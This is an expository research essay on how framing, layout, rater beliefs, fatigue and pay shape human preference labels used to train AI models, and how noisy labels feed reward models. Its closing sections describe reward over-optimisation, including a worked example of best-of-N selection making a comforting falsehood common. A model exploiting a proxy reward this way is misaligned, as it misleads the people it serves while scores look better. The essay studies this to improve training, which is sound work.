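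This is a *framing effect*, in which people's answers change with the description even though the relevant information stays the same. McDonald et al. (2021) call it a valence framing effect when the descriptions differ in whether they mention good or bad outcomes. If Tversky and Kahneman's two groups were otherwise alike, at least half of people would choose differently under the two wordings. Someone who on reflection cares only about how many people live can't have a considered preference for certainty in one version and for the gamble in the other. If she chooses that way, at least one of her answers is wrong by her own standards, but the answers don't show which.

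More thought may not remove the effects of wording. In a 2015 study that included the disease problem, Schwitzgebel and Cushman made some participants wait before answering and encouraged them to consider other ways of describing the case. Reflection still did not protect professional philosophers from framing and order effects. A label given after deliberation can therefore depend on the wording, so developers who collect slower judgments also need to vary the wording.

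*Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?* (Demaree-Cotton, 2014) replies that most moral judgments survive reframing, so the evidence doesn't show that moral intuitions are unreliable in general. *Reliable but not home free?* (2016) counters that framing can change how strongly people hold a judgment even when the verdict stays the same. When raters give scores for AI training, a rater might disapprove of a response under either wording but give it a 2 under one and a 3 under the other, and a model trained on those scores would learn the difference.

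It is also hard to count how many moral judgments survive rewording. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021) point out that earlier experiments gave each wording to a separate group, so those experiments can't show how many individuals would change their answers. In *Moral framing effects within subjects*, they tested four types of framing effect on the same people and concluded that the results strengthen the case against the reliability of some moral judgments. Some participants in their later retest switched sides without any reframing, so even this design needs a comparison with ordinary inconsistency.

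### Asking about a feature or about a rule

Developers also decide which question to ask. Suppose a company bans responses that help users deceive their relatives. It could ask raters whether a response gives such help, or whether it breaks the rule. The answers should match, because the rule depends only on whether a response gives that help.

*Judging facts, judging norms* (Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues, 2023) found that people's reports of an item's features often don't match people's judgments of whether the item breaks a rule. The researchers invented four codes: a dress code, a school meal policy, a code for dogs in an apartment building and guidelines for online comments. Each code banned three features, such as high sugar content in a meal. One group of online workers said whether each feature was present, without seeing the code, and the researchers counted a violation if a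 worker reported any of the three. Another group read the code and said whether the item broke it. For each code, 20 people per group judged each of 2,000 photographs or comments. The study measured judgments of rule-breaking, which resemble moral judgments, but none of the items was AI output.

Labels from people who only identified features yielded more violations than the other group's labels. The average gap was less than 8 percentage points for clothing and comments, and between 15 and 20 points for meals and dogs. The two groups gave significantly different answers on 3.5% of the comments and 37.8% of the meals. They differed significantly on 63% of the meals on which the feature group disagreed among themselves.

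Part of this gap could come from how the researchers combined the answers. If a worker wrongly reports each absent feature 5% of the time, asking about three features will produce a false violation in about 14% of cases. Balagopalan and colleagues found that the feature group also reported 11 of the 12 individual features more often, which suggests that combining the answers doesn't explain the whole gap. But the rule group ticked features as reasons for a verdict, so someone who had just decided that a dog was allowed had little reason to tick "aggressive".

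Other explanations for the gap had less support. Telling the feature group what the items were for, such as clothes for an office or school, did not close it. In checks on smaller samples, Balagopalan and colleagues found no significant change when workers were asked about compliance instead of violation, or when they assessed the features before giving a verdict. The researchers suggest that people who know they are judging a violation give the benefit of the doubt because a false accusation is more likely to harm someone than a wrong description.

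The researchers then trained image and text classifiers on each set of labels and tested them on new items, using the direct rule judgments as the correct answers. Classifiers trained on feature labels were less accurate and flagged more items that broke no rule. The drop in accuracy was about as large as that from adding 20–40% random errors to the training labels or discarding 50–95% of the training data. On the comments, switching to rule labels improved accuracy by about 5.5%, compared with about 2.1% for switching to a larger model, although results for comments varied considerably between training runs.

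The test favours rule labels because a model trained on answers to one question should be better at predicting more answers to it. The study had no deliberated labels, so it cannot show which group was closer to a considered judgment. The rule group's leniency could reflect proper concern for the person who might be punished, or just reluctance to accuse anyone. Still, the results are relevant to OpenAI's decision to replace a direct question about potential harm with narrower items when it built InstructGPT. If raters of AI responses behave like these workers, such a change can affect how many responses they flag, even if their views of harm stay the same.

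### Scores and choices

If raters give response A a 5 and response B a 4, we would expect raters who see both to choose A. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, tested this using ratings of the general quality of AI responses, not their morality. Workers scored 1,000 responses from Alpaca-7B, a small early chatbot model, one at a time on a scale from 1 to 7. Other workers saw the same responses in 500 pairs and chose the better one or called them equal. The researchers combined three workers' answers for each item.

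Scores and direct comparisons gave the same result for only 40.6% of pairs. About 33% would have matched by chance, given how often each format produced each result. Most of the mismatches were ties in one format but not the other. One response scored higher but the other won the comparison in only 14.2% of all pairs. But both formats produced a winner in only about 41% of pairs, and the winners differed in roughly a third of those.

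Differences between people must account for some of the conflict, because 13 workers gave the scores and 13 others made the choices. But when Bansal and colleagues had a single AI model, GPT-3.5-Turbo, do both tasks, its scores and choices still disagreed on 58% of pairs. They also collected scores for two responses shown together and compared them with the scores for responses shown alone. The implied winners also disagreed in 58% of 500 comparisons, so whether responses are shown alone or together may matter as much as whether the rater gives a number or a choice.

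In one example, workers who chose between two responses preferred the denser one because the other seemed dull. Workers who scored the responses separately marked the dense one down heavily for not following the instructions and gave the dull one an average score. Both concerns are reasonable, but each format drew attention to a different one.

Comparing two replies could help raters judge moral content. A rater who sees only a warm reply telling a grieving daughter that nothing could have saved her father may have no reason to doubt it. If a second reply says that earlier treatment might have helped, the rater can see that the two conflict and may check. But Termignon and colleagues say that linguistic and stylistic differences also stand out more when responses appear side by side. They describe this as an advantage of the French voting site, though such differences shouldn't necessarily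 decide a moral question.

The answer format can change which trained model looks better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5-Turbo's scores and another on its choices. Each reward model then picked the best of 64 responses from Alpaca, and human workers compared those picks with responses from an OpenAI model. When workers chose between responses, Alpaca's win rate was 34% without a reward model, 39% with the one trained on scores and 45% with the one trained on choices. When workers gave scores instead, the reward model trained on scores raised the win rate by 5 points and the one trained on choices raised it by 4.3.

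### Screen layout and the order of questions

Smaller design decisions also affect labels. *Annotation Sensitivity* (Kern, Eckman and colleagues, 2023) is named for the effect of data collection methods on labels and on the models trained with them. The researchers randomly assigned each of 917 American online workers to one of five screen layouts and had them judge whether tweets contained hate speech or offensive language. Every layout used the same 3,000 tweets and definitions, and three workers judged each tweet in each layout. These judgments are partly moral, but they concern tweets, not AI responses.

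| Layout | Offensive language | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| Both questions on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| Hate speech for all tweets, then offensive language for all | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| Offensive language for all tweets, then hate speech for all | 59.0% | 31.8% |

The single screen produced the fewest labels of both kinds. Kern and colleagues suspect it is also the most common layout, because it takes the fewest clicks. A worker who has ticked one box may feel she has finished with the tweet, whereas a separate screen makes her answer the second question too.

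An earlier experiment by Beck and colleagues in 2022, which Kern and colleagues describe, found a different pattern. Workers labelled 41.3% of tweets as hate speech when both questions were on one screen, 46.6% when the hate speech question came first on a separate screen, and 39.3% when it came second. They labelled 40.0% as offensive language on the single screen, compared with 35.4% and 33.8% on separate screens. The single screen raised the offensive-language share in one experiment and lowered it in the other, so developers can't apply a standard correction for layout.

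The layout also affected classifiers when Kern and colleagues trained a separate set of language models on the labels from each layout. Models from the four split layouts agreed with each other about offensive language at 0.86 to 0.90, on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, but agreed with models from the single screen at only 0.68 to 0.75. Accuracy differed less. On test labels from all layouts, balanced accuracy for offensive language (the average of the accuracy on offensive tweets and the accuracy on inoffensive ones) was 77% after training on the single-screen labels and 79–80% after training on the others. Models did no better on test labels from their own layout than on the rest.

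The previous item can also affect a rating. *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, by Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, reports evidence from three datasets that giving a label makes a rater more or less likely to give the same label to the next item, and that a poor item can raise or lower the next score. A rater who has just read a cruel response may find a merely cold one kind. If each rater sees the items in a different random order, much of this effect becomes random noise. Developers can also vary the layout between raters and measure how much the labels change. But the average over five layouts isn't necessarily closer to people's considered judgment than the result from a single good layout.

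### What raters believe about the system

Ratings depend partly on beliefs that raters bring to the task. For example, a car that is learning to drive might be able to take a short road along a cliff or a longer road inland. The cliff road is better for a perfect driver but worse for a poor one, so a rater who wants to train the car well has to guess how well it will drive after training.

In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025), Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues tested whether such guesses affect preferences. Before rating, one group watched a simulated car drive safely, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third watched neither video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips of legal driving. In each pair, one car saved time and the other left more room for error. The comparisons did not involve text or an explicit moral question.

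People who watched the crash preferred safer driving more than people who watched the good driver did. The difference was statistically significant but small. If we picked one person at random from each group, the one who saw the crash would have the safer average about 31 percentage points more often than the other. Neither group differed significantly from the people who watched no video, so we can't tell whether the crash made people more cautious, the good driving made them less so, or both.

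Of 259 participants, 146 passed the attention and quality checks, and the final analysis used 46 from each group. It included only answers that people gave with extremely high confidence, because Dandekar and colleagues thought low confidence often meant that someone was rushing or confused. But the videos may have changed which answers people felt confident about, so the effect on these answers may not match the effect on all answers.

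A rater who allows for a car's limits isn't making a mistake. In a simulation, Dandekar and colleagues had an artificial rater train an agent to cross a grid with dangerous cells. When the agent moved at random half the time, labels that allowed for this led to an average return of −7.4, compared with −8.5 for labels that assumed flawless control. When the agent had flawless control, labels that assumed it moved at random half the time cut its return from 7.9 to 3.5. But when the agent moved at random 10% of the time, labels that assumed flawless control worked better than labels that allowed for the random moves.

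The researchers recommend showing raters typical examples of what the system currently does, and warn that showing selected examples would be a form of manipulation. Ratings of chatbots could also depend on what raters believe about the system. A rater who thinks a chatbot often invents medical facts may prefer "ask your doctor" to a specific answer, while a rater who trusts it prefers the specific answer. If both accept the same level of risk, their labels would look like a moral disagreement when they disagree only about the chatbot's accuracy.

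### Length, lists and refusals

Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, examined which features of AI responses go with high ratings. They used the PRISM dataset, whose 1,396 participants first said how important seven qualities, such as factuality and safety, were to them and then held several conversations. Up to four AI models answered each opening message, and the participant scored every answer from 1 to 100. About 60% of the conversations concerned the participant's values or a controversial subject, so participants were often rating answers with moral or political content. The models date from late 2023.

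Of the twelve features measured, length had the strongest association with ratings. An answer one standard deviation longer than usual for its conversation scored 5.6 points higher, after allowing for the other features, the model that wrote it and its position on the screen. The same increase in lists and headings went with a score 1.9 points higher, and the same increase in refusals or disclaimers went with a score 2.1 points lower. Cautious phrases made almost no difference.

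These effects are modest next to the total variation. The highest-rated and lowest-rated answers in a typical conversation were 52 points apart. An answer's model and position together explained about 20% of the variation within conversations, and adding all twelve features raised this to about 26%.

Chen and colleagues also tested whether the pattern held later in the conversations, when participants rated two answers from the same model. They used the average weight participants had given each feature in the first turn to predict which later answer each person would prefer. The predictions were right for 54.8% of 17,908 pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. This is a hard test because two answers from one model tend to be similar, but the result shows that these features predict any single choice only weakly.

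Each person's individual pattern was even less informative. When the researchers split each participant's conversations into two random halves and estimated feature weights from each, the two sets of weights had an average correlation of only 0.02. Adding personal weights to a model based on everyone's ratings did not help it predict which of two answers a person would score higher, though it made predictions of the scores themselves slightly more accurate. People probably differ in lasting ways, especially in how much they like long answers, but a typical participant had only six conversations, too few to measure this. A developer therefore can't work out what an individual rater cares about from a handful of ratings.

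Asking people directly what they value has limits too. Participants who said they cared most about a quality, such as factuality, didn't reliably give higher ratings to answers that scored well on a simple text measure of it, such as the density of numbers and names. They did give relatively higher ratings to models that other participants had found strong on that quality. So people may know their own priorities, and counting numbers and names may be a poor way to measure factuality. Participants also stated their priorities quickly, on a slider, so a mismatch between those priorities and their ratings wouldn't prove the ratings wrong.

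Refusals are harder to interpret. A refusal may deserve a lower score if the question was harmless. But a careful judge can also prefer a refusal, even if it may disappoint someone who came to the site to see what chatbots can do. Participants penalized refusals less in conversations about controversial subjects, which suggests that they made some allowance for the topic.

### When a preference for length is an error

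Longer answers often contain more substance. In a made-up example, a woman asks whether to tell a friend that the friend's husband is having an affair. A short reply advises her to speak to the husband first and give him a week to confess. One longer reply adds that the friend may already know, and that warning the husband could be dangerous if he is violent. Another longer reply repeats the short reply's advice three times under different headings. A rater who prefers the reply with the added points to the short one is responding to morally relevant considerations, and would probably still prefer it after an hour's thought. If they favor the repetitive reply over the short one just as strongly, they are using length as a proxy for substance.

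The PRISM data contain signs that the weight people give to length reflects both a preference they are aware of and a possibly mistaken impression of accuracy. Chen and colleagues detected requests for longer or more detailed answers from 24% of participants and for shorter answers from 7%, although their method missed most such requests. People who had asked for shorter answers gave length less weight in other conversations, so for them this weight reflects something they knowingly want. But participants also perceived longer answers as more factual, and the study did not check whether they were. Chen and colleagues cite earlier work in which people judged assertive answers to be more factual than they were, and length could mislead people in a similar way.

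Not every dataset shows a preference for longer responses. In Bansal and colleagues' comparisons, the preferred and rejected responses both averaged 49.5 words. All the responses came from one model with a low length limit, so they may not have differed enough for length to matter. In PRISM, the association with length also fell from 5.6 points to 1.8 when both answers came from the same model.

Researchers can separate the effect of length from that of substance by making a response longer without adding information. Bansal and colleagues describe an earlier study that put a reworded copy of a list in front of the original, and AI judges preferred the padded version. A test with human raters could also point out the repetition after the first rating. Raters who then switch to the shorter version would be correcting an error by their own standards. If they still prefer the longer one, they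 may find the repetition clear or reassuring, and a developer could reasonably decide to give them what they like.

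## Fatigue, workload and pay

The elicitation conditions also include a rater's workload and pay. Ratings may get worse over time for three different reasons, although people tend to blame fatigue. A rater's attention can fade during a long session. Her standards can drift over weeks, so that a reply she called rude in March seems merely blunt in May. Or she may be saving effort on purpose, because she earns more if she finishes sooner. Knowing which problem a dataset has is useful because a break only helps with fading attention.

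| Problem | Likely trace in the data | What else could leave the same trace |
|---|---|---|
| Attention fades within a session | Ratings become more erratic towards the end of a session and recover after a break | Raters leave the hard items until last |
| Standards drift over weeks | The share of each label changes between days but stays flat within a day | The items changed, or the rater got better at the task |
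| Raters save effort on purpose | Long items get no more time than short ones, and speed changes when pay or checks change | Practised raters need less time |

*I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of a figure of speech in research papers, contains an apparent example of drift. One annotator, labelling two batches on different days, marked 5.6% of the examples from 2026 papers as annoying in the first and 10.0% in the second. The rate was flat within each batch, so tiredness during a session can't explain the jump. The researchers had analysed the first batch before anyone labelled the second, which may have changed what the annotator noticed.

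Faster labelling alone is a poor sign of fatigue. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026), people who labelled techniques of social influence became significantly faster, but their agreement with each other barely changed, from 0.319 to 0.327 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They probably sped up because of practice rather than fatigue.

### Falling agreement in a Setswana dataset

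*Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed recent record of declining agreement. Three students, all native speakers of Setswana, a language of southern Africa, labelled 3,565 tweets as positive, negative, neutral, mixed or indeterminate. They labelled 65 tweets for training, then seven batches of 500 between March and May. The task involved neither moral judgments nor ratings of AI output.

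The students' agreement score fell from 0.92 in the first full batch to 0.60 in the last. Two students gave the same tweet the same label about 94% of the time at first and about 70% of the time at the end. More than half of the fall came between the fourth and fifth batches. The score for the whole dataset was 0.76, which counts as "excellent" by convention but does not show the decline.

The students' runs of identical labels also grew longer, from an average of 1.4 to 1.5 labels in training to 1.7 to 1.9 in the last two batches. The increase was clearest for two of the three students. Abdulmumin and colleagues take this as a sign of labelling on autopilot. But runs also occur by chance. About 42% of the tweets in the finished dataset are negative, 43% neutral and 15% positive, and in random order they would produce runs averaging about 1.6 labels. If a batch were 60% neutral, 30% negative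 and 10% positive, the average would be about 1.85 even if everyone read every tweet. The researchers didn't allow for the mix of labels when they counted runs, so the longer runs are weak evidence of inattention.

Labeling speed had no meaningful link to agreement among the students. The median time between labels fell from about 20 seconds in training to under 9 seconds by the sixth batch, but most of the drop came early, while agreement was still high. The students also took about as long to label tweets they agreed on as tweets they disagreed on.

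### Why labels given within a minute matched

What predicted agreement best was how close together in time the three students had labelled a tweet.

| Time between the first and last label | Tweets | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 minute | 901 | 0.98 |
| 1 to 60 minutes | 120 | 0.80 |
| 1 hour to 1 day | 386 | 0.80 |
| More than 1 day | 2,148 | 0.65 |

Abdulmumin and colleagues suggest that students who labelled a tweet at the same time had similar energy levels and read borderline cases the same way. They also point to the academic calendar. The fifth batch coincided with the end of a teaching quarter, when students have many tests and deadlines, and the last overlapped with preparation for the end of the semester. Busy students would have spread their work over more days.

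But the timing is hard to separate from the order of the batches. The three labels for a tweet were on average less than a day apart in the first two batches and more than twenty days apart in the last. If agreement fell for some other reason, such as fading memories of the training, tweets labelled close together would still show higher agreement because more of them came from the early batches. Comparing tweets labelled close together with tweets labelled further apart in the same batch would help, but the researchers don't report this comparison.

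The students may also have talked to each other. At 9 to 20 seconds a tweet, anyone a few tweets ahead would soon be more than a minute ahead, so three people can hardly have stayed within a minute of each other on 901 tweets unless they sat down to work at the same time. The software hid their labels from one another, but they could still have conferred. Agreement of 0.98 is surprisingly high for tweets that the researchers describe as often ironic and ambiguous. It drops to 0.80 once the gap exceeds a minute and stays there for gaps of up to a day. Standards don't drift in a few minutes, so conferring fits this pattern better than drift does, although the group between a minute and an hour is small.

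If the students did confer early on and later worked alone, part of the 32-point fall would reflect the end of their conversations rather than fatigue. Based on the study, Abdulmumin and colleagues recommend having everyone finish a batch within about 48 hours or label the same items together in a live session. Following this advice might well raise agreement, but on a moral question, agreement could rise because two raters went along with the third.

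### Tired raters and hungry judges

There is less evidence about fatigue within a single session. Henley and Piorkowski (2024), in *Supporting Annotators with Affordances for Efficiently Labeling Conversational Data*, tested a new labelling tool on ten employees of a large technology company. The participants judged whether messages in customers' conversations with a shopping chatbot followed rules of good conversation, such as giving neither too much nor too little information. They were at least partly rating AI output, though not on moral grounds.

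Henley and Piorkowski write in their conclusion that annotators began to show signs of fatigue after an hour. They report no measurement of fatigue, and the participants labelled for only 50 minutes, in two blocks of 25, within a session of about 75 minutes. Every participant completed more labels in the second block than in the first. The remark is reasonable coming from people who watched the sessions, but it doesn't give developers a basis for limiting working hours.

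*Decision fatigue* is the idea that making many decisions in a row pushes people towards the easiest or safest option. In a well-known 2011 study of it, Shai Danziger, Jonathan Levav and Liora Avnaim-Pesso analysed about 1,100 rulings by Israeli judges, mostly on requests for parole. Judges granted about 65% of requests at the start of a session, almost none by the end, and about 65% again after a break for food. If raters behaved like this, fatigue would systematically shift their ratings towards a default, such as preferring whichever response refuses to help.

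But the cases did not come up in random order. Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard pointed out that prisoners without a lawyer, who succeed less often, usually came last before a break. Danziger and colleagues replied that the pattern remained when they took legal representation into account. Andreas Glöckner later showed by simulation that judges' planning could also produce part of the drop. Favourable rulings take longer, so a judge who avoids starting a long case just before a break will mostly refuse requests in the last few minutes. Fatigue may still have some effect, but the fall from 65% to nearly zero is too large to attribute to fatigue alone.

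Psychologists used to explain such results by *ego depletion*, the theory that self-control draws on a limited supply that effort uses up. Large replications gave it little support. In 2016, 23 laboratories tested more than 2,000 people and found an effect close to zero, as did 36 laboratories with more than 3,500 people in 2021. Another project, with twelve laboratories, found a very small effect. Ego depletion is therefore not an established reason to expect worse ratings late in the day, although the tiring tasks in these experiments lasted only minutes, so the results don't show that people stay sharp through six hours of labelling.

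Tinghög and colleagues came closest to testing how fatigue affects moral judgments, and found no significant overall effect of a distracting or tiring task. No published experiment appears to have done this for moral ratings of AI responses. Researchers could run one without much difficulty by paying raters by the hour and showing them the same moral questions in random order, so that each question came early for some raters and late for others.

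### Careless labels as coin flips

Whatever makes raters careless, a simple model describes what it does to the data. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, assume that a rater gives a share η (the Greek letter eta) of her labels carefully and flips a coin for the rest. If a share p of careful labels would favour response A, then:

P(label favours A) = η·p + (1 − η)/2

Suppose 80% of careful labels would favour A, and η, the share of labels made carefully, is 0.7. The careful labels contribute 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 and the coin flips contribute 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15, so A gets 71% of the labels. The score gap in the Bradley-Terry formula then shrinks from 1.39 to 0.90. Christiano and colleagues allowed for 10% random answers, which is the same model with η set to 0.9.

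Coin flips alone can't turn a majority into a minority. A developer who knows η can even undo their effect, since (0.71 − 0.15)/0.7 = 0.8, but can't work out η from the choices alone.

The model understates the harm careless raters can do, because it assumes they have no habits. A rater who is saving effort may always pick the longer response. If 30% of labels are chosen this way and 60% of the remaining, careful labels favour the shorter response, the shorter response gets only 42% of all labels, and the longer one wins the majority.

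Liu and colleagues also use the same η for every item, but raters probably put the least effort into long and difficult ones. Suppose η is 0.9 on short questions about style and 0.5 on long questions about whether to deceive a relative. An 80% preference would then appear as 77% on the style questions and 65% on the deception questions. The reward model's score gap would be about half as large for deception as for style, as if raters cared less about deception, when they had only read those questions less carefully.

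A careful label in this model can still be a quick rating, given in ninety seconds, and not a considered judgment.

### How pay and checks affect care

If a platform pays 50 cents per comparison, a rater who takes two minutes over each one earns $15 an hour, and a rater who takes one minute earns $30. Unless the platform can tell careful ratings from rushed ones, the first rater halves her pay by reading carefully. Hourly pay removes this incentive to rush, but a quota or a time limit brings it back.

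Liu and colleagues assume the rater chooses η by weighing the effort of care against the pay she expects. The company can't see η, so it has to estimate it, usually by having an expert relabel some of the rater's items and counting how often they agree. This works badly when people legitimately differ. If careful raters and the expert each favour A 80% of the time, a perfectly careful rater matches the expert on 68% of items, while a rater who flips a coin for three labels in ten still matches on about 63%.

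Telling the two apart therefore takes many checks. On three of the four preference datasets Liu and colleagues examined, even an ideal test would need 100 to 500 checked labels to get errors down to a reasonable level. For someone who produces 1,000 labels a week, that could mean checking a few hundred every week, and a company that can afford this might as well have the experts do the labelling. Liu and colleagues recommend showing raters some items twice instead, although a rater who always picks the longer response would pass that test.

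The form of the payment matters as well. When raters get a bonus for passing a quality threshold, extra care raises expected pay mainly for those close to the threshold, and much less for those far above or below it. Liu and colleagues prove that pay that rises steadily with measured quality does better than a bonus as the number of checks grows. If the company checks four times as many labels, its loss from not being able to observe effort falls to roughly a quarter under steadily rising pay, but only to a little under half with a bonus. The proof assumes that raters calculate their best choice, and real raters may respond differently.

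Paying raters for agreeing with an expert has another drawback on moral questions, because it rewards them for guessing the expert's opinion. A rater who thinks it wrong to disable her father's car, but expects the reviewer to put road safety first, stands to lose money by saying what she thinks. For much the same reason, Rawls excluded judgments from which the person judging could gain.

### Time limits, quotas and wages

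Developers rarely publish their raters' working conditions, so most of the evidence comes from workers. In September 2025, the Google workers' union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity published *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, which combines a survey of 160 data workers in the United States with 15 interviews. The median wage was $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week. More than half of the workers who had an estimated time for each task said it was often too short to do the task accurately, and 87% of respondents said they regularly got tasks they had not been trained for.

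Two-thirds of workers in the union's survey spent at least three hours a week waiting at their computers for tasks, and only 30% of respondents were paid for such time. At the median wage and hours, someone who also waits eight unpaid hours a week earns less than $12 an hour, counting that time. She has good reason to take tasks while they are available and finish them fast. The union has an interest in these findings. Its respondents also do several kinds of data work, including rating search results, so the percentages may not hold for people who compare chatbot responses.

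Some specialists earn more but can face similar time pressure. Bianet's *Humans in the machine*, from October 2026, describes a communications expert who trained models for a leading AI laboratory through a contracting firm. She said the client sharply cut the time allowed for each task and withheld pay for tasks that ran over. At about the same time, the number of people on the project tripled, so they had to compete for work. This is one anonymous person's account, but under such a rule, raters who reconsider a judgment after the deadline do so unpaid.

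When Google's chatbot was still called Bard, contractors already had as little as three minutes to audit an answer, according to a Bloomberg report from that time quoted by OSnews. The subjects included medication doses and state laws. Reading a pair of responses as long as those in the mouse-tracking study would take half that time, leaving about ninety seconds to look up a dose.

Some raters hand the work to a chatbot. *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) reported that several of the thousands of contractors improving OpenAI's models had lost their jobs for doing so. The coin-flip model doesn't describe their labels, because a chatbot's choices can be consistent and sensible. The labels might pass most quality checks, but they record the chatbot's preferences rather than the rater's.

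According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work*, which summarizes Cox's reporting, reviewers treat unusually fast work as one sign that a contractor used AI. A contractor who knows this can wait before submitting, which would make long response times even weaker evidence of how much thought went into a label. Some related assignments, in which contractors score replies in real ChatGPT conversations for faults such as flattery, reportedly pay more than $50 an hour.

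Another contractor, who had worked for several AI companies, admitted to either choosing at random or deliberately picking the worst response. The random choices are the coin flips that Liu and colleagues describe. Reversed labels do twice as much damage as random ones. If 80% of careful labels would favour A, replacing one with a coin flip lowers the chance of a vote for A from 80% to 50%, while reversing it lowers it to 20%.

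## What training does with the gap between quick and considered judgments

Developers who train on quick ratings can tolerate a lot of random error, but much less error that raters share. Suppose 70% of raters choose response A over response B after ten seconds, which gives A a lead of 0.85 in the Bradley-Terry formula. A software fault then reverses 10% of the labels at random. A keeps 90% of its own votes and gains 10% of B's, so its share falls to 66% and its Bradley-Terry lead to 0.66. The reward model still ranks A above B, and would as long as the fault reversed fewer than half of the labels.

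Now suppose the software works, but only 40% of the same raters would choose A after careful thought, perhaps because A contains a comforting falsehood. The right score gap is then −0.41, and the reward model ranks the two responses in the wrong order. Collecting more quick labels would only make the wrong order look more certain.

### Reversing labels on purpose

Wu, whose experiment with swapped choices showed that people seldom notice a switch, also tested how much random label error reward models can tolerate. Wu took about 161,000 training pairs from Anthropic's public preference data, reversed 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the labels at random, and trained reward models on the results. Wu then tested the models on 8,552 other pairs with their original labels. The two models, with 86 million and 2 billion parameters, were small by commercial standards.

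Reversing about 16% of the labels halved the average score gap between chosen and rejected responses for the smaller model, and reversing about 33% halved it for the larger one. Accuracy, the share of test pairs on which the reward model agrees with the human label, changed little. For the smaller model, it fell by 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels reversed and by 4.5 points with 30% reversed. Accuracy depends only on which response scores higher, so the gaps can shrink a lot before it drops.

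Smaller gaps between scores do little harm by themselves, since a developer could widen them by doubling all the scores. But with 10% of labels reversed, the smaller model also gave the higher score to a different response than the uncorrupted model did on 11% of test pairs. Some of these changes made its choice match the human label and others made it no longer match, so their effects on accuracy mostly cancelled out. Corruption may not explain all of the changes, because two models trained on clean labels from different random starting points would also differ on some pairs.

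Scores correlated more strongly with response length as the labels got noisier. The correlation rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% of them reversed. Random errors in the labels can therefore cause a systematic error in the model.

Which labels were wrong also mattered. When Wu reversed the 30% of pairs with the largest score gaps, the models kept most of what they had learned. When Wu reversed the 30% with the smallest gaps, they lost nearly all of it, and the smaller model disagreed with its uncorrupted version on 40% of test pairs, compared with 23% after the clear cases were reversed. Wu attributes this to close pairs contributing most to what a reward model learns. The kidney study found that people are also most likely to change their answers on close pairs. However, Wu reversed every label in the group, whereas a rater who can't decide would reverse about half.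 The test therefore resembles a bias that raters share on difficult questions more than it resembles ordinary wavering.

Wu then tested whether corrupted reward models choose worse responses. A language model wrote 64 responses to each of 200 prompts. Each reward model selected the response it scored highest, from either the first few or all 64, and the uncorrupted reward model scored the selections. This procedure, called *best-of-N* selection, improved the score by 0.335 when the reward model was trained on clean labels and by almost nothing when half the labels were reversed. The second result was inevitable because labels reversed half the time carry no information about which response people preferred. But the corrupted models' own scores kept rising as they had more responses to choose from. The highest of 64 numbers is usually larger than the highest of 8, whatever the numbers measure,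 so a developer who watched only those scores would see steady improvement even if the responses were no better.

Statistical tests can detect even 10% corruption, but they need several retrained models or a reference model known to be clean, which developers rarely have. Wu mentions a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset. Correcting the bug changed the preferred response in nearly half of the examples, yet people found it only by inspecting the data by hand, months after release.

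### Picking the highest score

Choosing the draft that a reward model scores highest can make a rare error common. Suppose a chatbot drafts replies to the daughter whose father died of a stroke, and one draft in a hundred falsely assures her that nothing could have saved him. The reward model, trained on ten-second ratings, scores this falsehood above every honest draft. If the chatbot sends its first draft, she gets the falsehood 1% of the time. If it sends the highest-scoring draft, she gets the falsehood 15% of the time with 16 drafts, 47% with 64 and 92% with 256. Yet the reward model could rank 98% of randomly chosen pairs of drafts correctly, because only 2% of pairs include both the falsehood and an honest reply.

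*Over-optimisation* occurs when pushing a proxy score higher makes the outputs worse by the standard the proxy was meant to represent. It is a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. Both reinforcement learning and best-of-N selection can cause it, since both favour whatever scores highest.

The first systematic measurement came from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a large reward model from the InstructGPT project in place of people. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and smaller reward models learned from its labels. The researchers then optimized against the smaller models and tracked the gold score, which rose at first and later fell. For best-of-N selection, it followed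 a simple curve:

R(d) = d(α − βd)

R is the improvement in the gold score, and d measures how far the selected outputs have moved from what the original model would typically write. It is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard statistical distance. The constant α sets how fast the score improves at first, and β sets how fast the proxy's errors reduce that improvement. The improvement peaks at d = α/2β and returns to zero at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, log d replaces the d inside the brackets.

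Larger reward models and more labels raised the gold score, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Gao and colleagues also tested the usual RLHF penalty for drifting from the original model. In their experiments, it worked like stopping training early. It did not produce a better gold score for the same amount of drift, although they warn that this result may depend on their settings.

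They also worked out when random error could cause such a fall. Suppose a response's score is its true quality plus independent noise, and both follow a bell curve. Then:

expected quality above average = score above average × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(noise))

If the noise varies as much as the quality does, a response that scores 2 points above average is really 1 point better on average. Selecting it helps less than it appears to, but higher-scoring responses are still better on average. Such simple noise cannot make the gold score fall, so the proxies must have had other errors, such as rare but very large ones or ones tied to features that training can exaggerate. The false reassurance to the daughter is one such error.

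The gold model had learned from quick ratings, so the experiment measured only how badly a reward model copies such ratings. Any difference between those ratings and people's considered judgments is an additional source of error.

### How much more labels help

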